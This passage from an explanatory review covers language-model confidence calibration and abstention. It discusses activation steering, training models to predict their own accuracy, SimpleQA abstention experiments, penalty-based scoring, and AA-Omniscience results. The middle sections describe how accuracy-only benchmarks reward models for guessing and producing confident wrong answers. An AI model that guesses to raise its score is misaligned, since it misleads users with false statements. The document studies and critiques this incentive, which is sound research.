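If the information is in the activations, it might be possible to correct the score directly. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy direction to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then shifted the activations along the confidence direction until the stated score should match that estimate. On a set of math problems, this cut the ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The method needs graded answers and access to the model's internals. It also takes a lot of compute, since each final score was the average of 50 responses.

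*Position* (2026) proposes training models to predict how often they would be right over repeated attempts at a question, by rewarding accurate predictions. Unlike measuring answer frequency, this training requires an answer key.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried something similar with Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. Cacioli then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but the targets measure accuracy, since ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5%.

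The planned version failed. It left out the 893 questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, to avoid training on wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining examples had high confidence, so the model simply learned to state high confidence. Its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled, scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets. But the retrained model used almost only two confidence scores. It gave 95% to about half of its answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% to nearly all the others, of which 22.3% were right. Its ECE was therefore about 18 points, with overconfidence at the high score and underconfidence at the low one.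 Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%.

It is also unclear what models learn from such training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the right option. On topics kept out of the training data, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training. It was 0.73 after training, but the researchers then read the prediction from the model's activations instead of asking for a number.

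The predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy on questions close to the training data, and with consistency on less familiar topics. Consistency here means how strongly the model favoured one option over the others, whether or not that option was correct. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the new topics were much like the old ones, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

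For unfamiliar questions, training mostly taught the models to predict something close to their own answer frequency. Their predictions also had the same main weakness as answer frequency. On many of the medical questions where Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the same wrong option, its predicted accuracy was far too high.

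## Using confidence to decide when to answer

GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA was higher when its stated confidence was higher, so its confidence gave some indication of which answers were likely to be wrong. But in Wei and colleagues' accuracy test, the model left only 1.0% of the questions unattempted and got 60.8% wrong. o1-preview left 9.2% unattempted and got 48.1% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35.0% unattempted and got 36.1% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave fewer right answers than GPT-4o, but 44.5% of its attempts were right, compared with 38% of GPT-4o's.

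But a model that abstains often doesn't necessarily have good judgement. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku left 75.3% of the questions unattempted, and only 20.6% of its attempts were right. To abstain well, a model needs to discriminate between answers that are likely to be right and those that are likely to be wrong, and it needs a sensible confidence threshold below which it doesn't answer.

### Does confidence cause abstention?

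In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with one right and three wrong options per question. Some wrong options are easy to rule out, such as "Golden Gate" for the Frank Rosenblatt Award question.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 questions with no option to abstain and got 63.7% right. The researchers took its confidence from its token probabilities, which were far too high, so they flattened them with a temperature of 4.1, chosen on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The adjusted confidence had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90.

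GPT-4o then received the same questions with abstaining added as a fifth option. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and the advice that "it's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. The lower its confidence had been in the first round, the more often it abstained. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did.

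GPT-4o can abstain often when the prompt encourages it, but it didn't use its confidence very efficiently. Abstaining raised the accuracy of its answers only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it had answered only the 43.4% of questions on which it was most confident, about 94% of those answers would have been right, assuming that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Adding the fifth option may explain part of the shortfall, since it changed GPT-4o's preference among the four real options on 18% of the questions.

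To find out whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, then used the difference to push the model towards high or low confidence. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of 500 other questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence.

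This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers defined high confidence as a wide gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option, so the direction they found may partly represent the choice to abstain. The extra abstentions were also poorly targeted, since Gemma's answers were 59.2% accurate when it abstained most and 53.7% when it abstained least.

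Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but how much they abstained depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the most effective one.

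### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and a penalty for a wrong one. If the penalty is *L* and the chance of being right is *p*, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

When *L* is 1, a model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 75% when *L* is 3 and 90% when *L* is 9. Plain accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so even a tiny chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

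The table applies two penalties to the SimpleQA results. The last two columns are points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Incorrect (%) | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | −14.5 | −171 |

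At *L* = 9, Claude 3 Haiku scores highest of the four models despite giving the fewest right answers, but a program that never answered would score zero and beat them all. A high penalty mostly rewards not answering, unless the model is very accurate when it does answer.

The formula uses the actual chance of being right, so an overconfident model that applies it to its stated confidence will answer too often. Suppose *L* is 9 and a model answers whenever it states at least 90% confidence. If only 60% of those answers are right, it loses an average of 3 points per answer. A higher cut-off can fix this if the model's stated confidence is reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

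### The F-score also rewards guessing

Wei and colleagues summarise each model's results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *n* questions not attempted, it equals

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

They warn that the F-score makes it worthwhile to guess whenever a model is at least 50% sure. The incentive to guess is actually stronger than that. Suppose a model answers one more question that it would otherwise have left blank, with chance *p* of being right. If *D* is the denominator above, it becomes *D* + 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, and the numerator grows by 2*p* on average. The expected F-score rises when

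$$\frac{2c+2p}{D+1} > \frac{2c}{D}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{D} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

An extra answer therefore raises a model's F-score, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so it would gain from any answer with more than about a 19% chance of being right. For Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, the threshold is about 4%. The threshold reaches 50% only for a model with a perfect score.

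### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) blames part of the hallucination problem on this kind of scoring. It compares two models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

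In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that if a test gives abstentions the same zero as errors, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a technique that reduces hallucinations can seem to make a model worse if it also lowers accuracy. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough and that the main benchmarks have to change.

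They also repeated the comparison of the two small models. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers earned credit and to guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini left 1.5% unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

These figures also show that GPT-5-mini had chosen well when to abstain. The instruction led it to answer about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. About 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

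Accuracy scores reward guessing, but this argument doesn't show how much of the hallucination problem that explains. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain on half of SimpleQA while accuracy leaderboards were still dominant, so the incentive doesn't prevent developers from building cautious models.

Better scoring also can't give a model discrimination that it lacks. GPT-4o gets 38% of SimpleQA right, and an AUROC of 0.80 for confidence is typical of published results on factual questions. Again assuming bell curves of equal width, a model with both figures would have to abstain on about 96% of the questions, and give up about nine in ten of its right answers, for 90% of the answers it gave to be right. A developer might reasonably decide that users wouldn't want such a model, even if every leaderboard penalised errors.

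### Telling the model how errors count

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are test questions that include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. For example, a right answer might earn full credit, a wrong answer none, and an abstention 75%. This is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for errors, because in both cases a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

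In a test of the idea, four models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a consistency check. For the check, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. This is a crude way to measure answer frequency, with only two attempts per question.

When the questions didn't mention scoring, the check greatly reduced errors, but every model also gave fewer right answers. The error rates below follow from the scores Kalai and colleagues report with and without a penalty.

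| Model | Right, no check (%) | Right, with check (%) | Wrong, no check (%) | Wrong, with check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

With the check, GPT-5 lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones per 100 questions. The check is worthwhile for GPT-5 if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the threshold is about half. Yet all four models would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard with the check than without it. The remaining errors include mistakes that a model made both times.

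With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including no penalty. The researchers used a different procedure when there was no penalty, however. The rubric told the models never to abstain, so they picked the better of their two answers, which raised accuracy by only one or two points.

Stating the rules had a large effect even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 per question and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5, which had often abstained, raised its accuracy from 37% to 46% when told to guess.

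The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that less than 75% of the model's answers were right, although its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. This overconfidence shows in the model's decisions to answer, so it can be measured without asking for a confidence score.

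Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model that abstains properly when told the scoring rule may still guess in an ordinary conversation, where it has to estimate how serious a mistake would be. Tests that don't mention scoring are closer to ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained also provides no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

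### Calibration does not prevent hallucination

Good calibration reduces hallucinations only if the model, or the software around it, withholds low-confidence answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question incorrectly and states 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is zero, but a user who ignores the confidence scores gets only false statements. Conversely, a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible calibration error.

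OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can always abstain. It adds that a small model may recognise its limits more easily. For example, a model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

This may seem to contradict the title of a 2024 paper by Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. But their theorem is about the text prediction that a model learns in pre-training, and it uses "calibrated" in a different sense. In the version that Kalai and colleagues give in *Nature*, a model is calibrated if the texts to which it assigns a probability above a certain cut-off make up the same share of its own output as of the text it learned to imitate. The difference between the two shares is called *δ*, and pre-training tends to keep it small.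 For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove that, apart from some small correction terms,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of training facts that appear exactly once} \;-\; \delta.$$

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. A model that imitates its data will keep stating birthdays for people whose birthdays it never saw, and it can only guess them.

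The theorem doesn't imply that a model whose confidence matches its accuracy must hallucinate. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. It is badly calibrated as a text predictor, because its output doesn't resemble its training data, but its confidence in its answers could still be perfectly calibrated. By contrast, a model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance is right about once in 365 attempts, as its probabilities imply. It hallucinates almost every time it answers, but it could use those low probabilities to decide when to abstain.

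### Abstention in current models

For recent models, the best figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is a penalty of 1 for each error. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero.

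Scores have risen a great deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54 at the start of November 2026, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version is harder for most models because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left about 37% unanswered or partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also over four times as many wrong ones.

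Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which it defines as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This is the share of questions a model got wrong out of those it didn't get right, not out of all those it answered. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1's rate works out to about 69%, although it got only 22% of the questions wrong. By the same definition, GPT-4o's rate on SimpleQA is 98% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 51%.

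A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little, since a program that refused every question would score 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the older version of the test, was 1%, scored by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking of models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues want, since the main ranking now gives some credit for abstaining. But the hallucination rate is the share of errors among questions the model didn't answer correctly, so turning an abstention into a right answer raises it. If Claude Fable 5.1 did this once per 100 questions, its 22 errors would be out of 31 such questions instead of 32, and its hallucination rate would rise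 from 69% to 71%. With these weights, that rise would roughly cancel the gain in accuracy, so the model would get almost no credit for the extra right answer.
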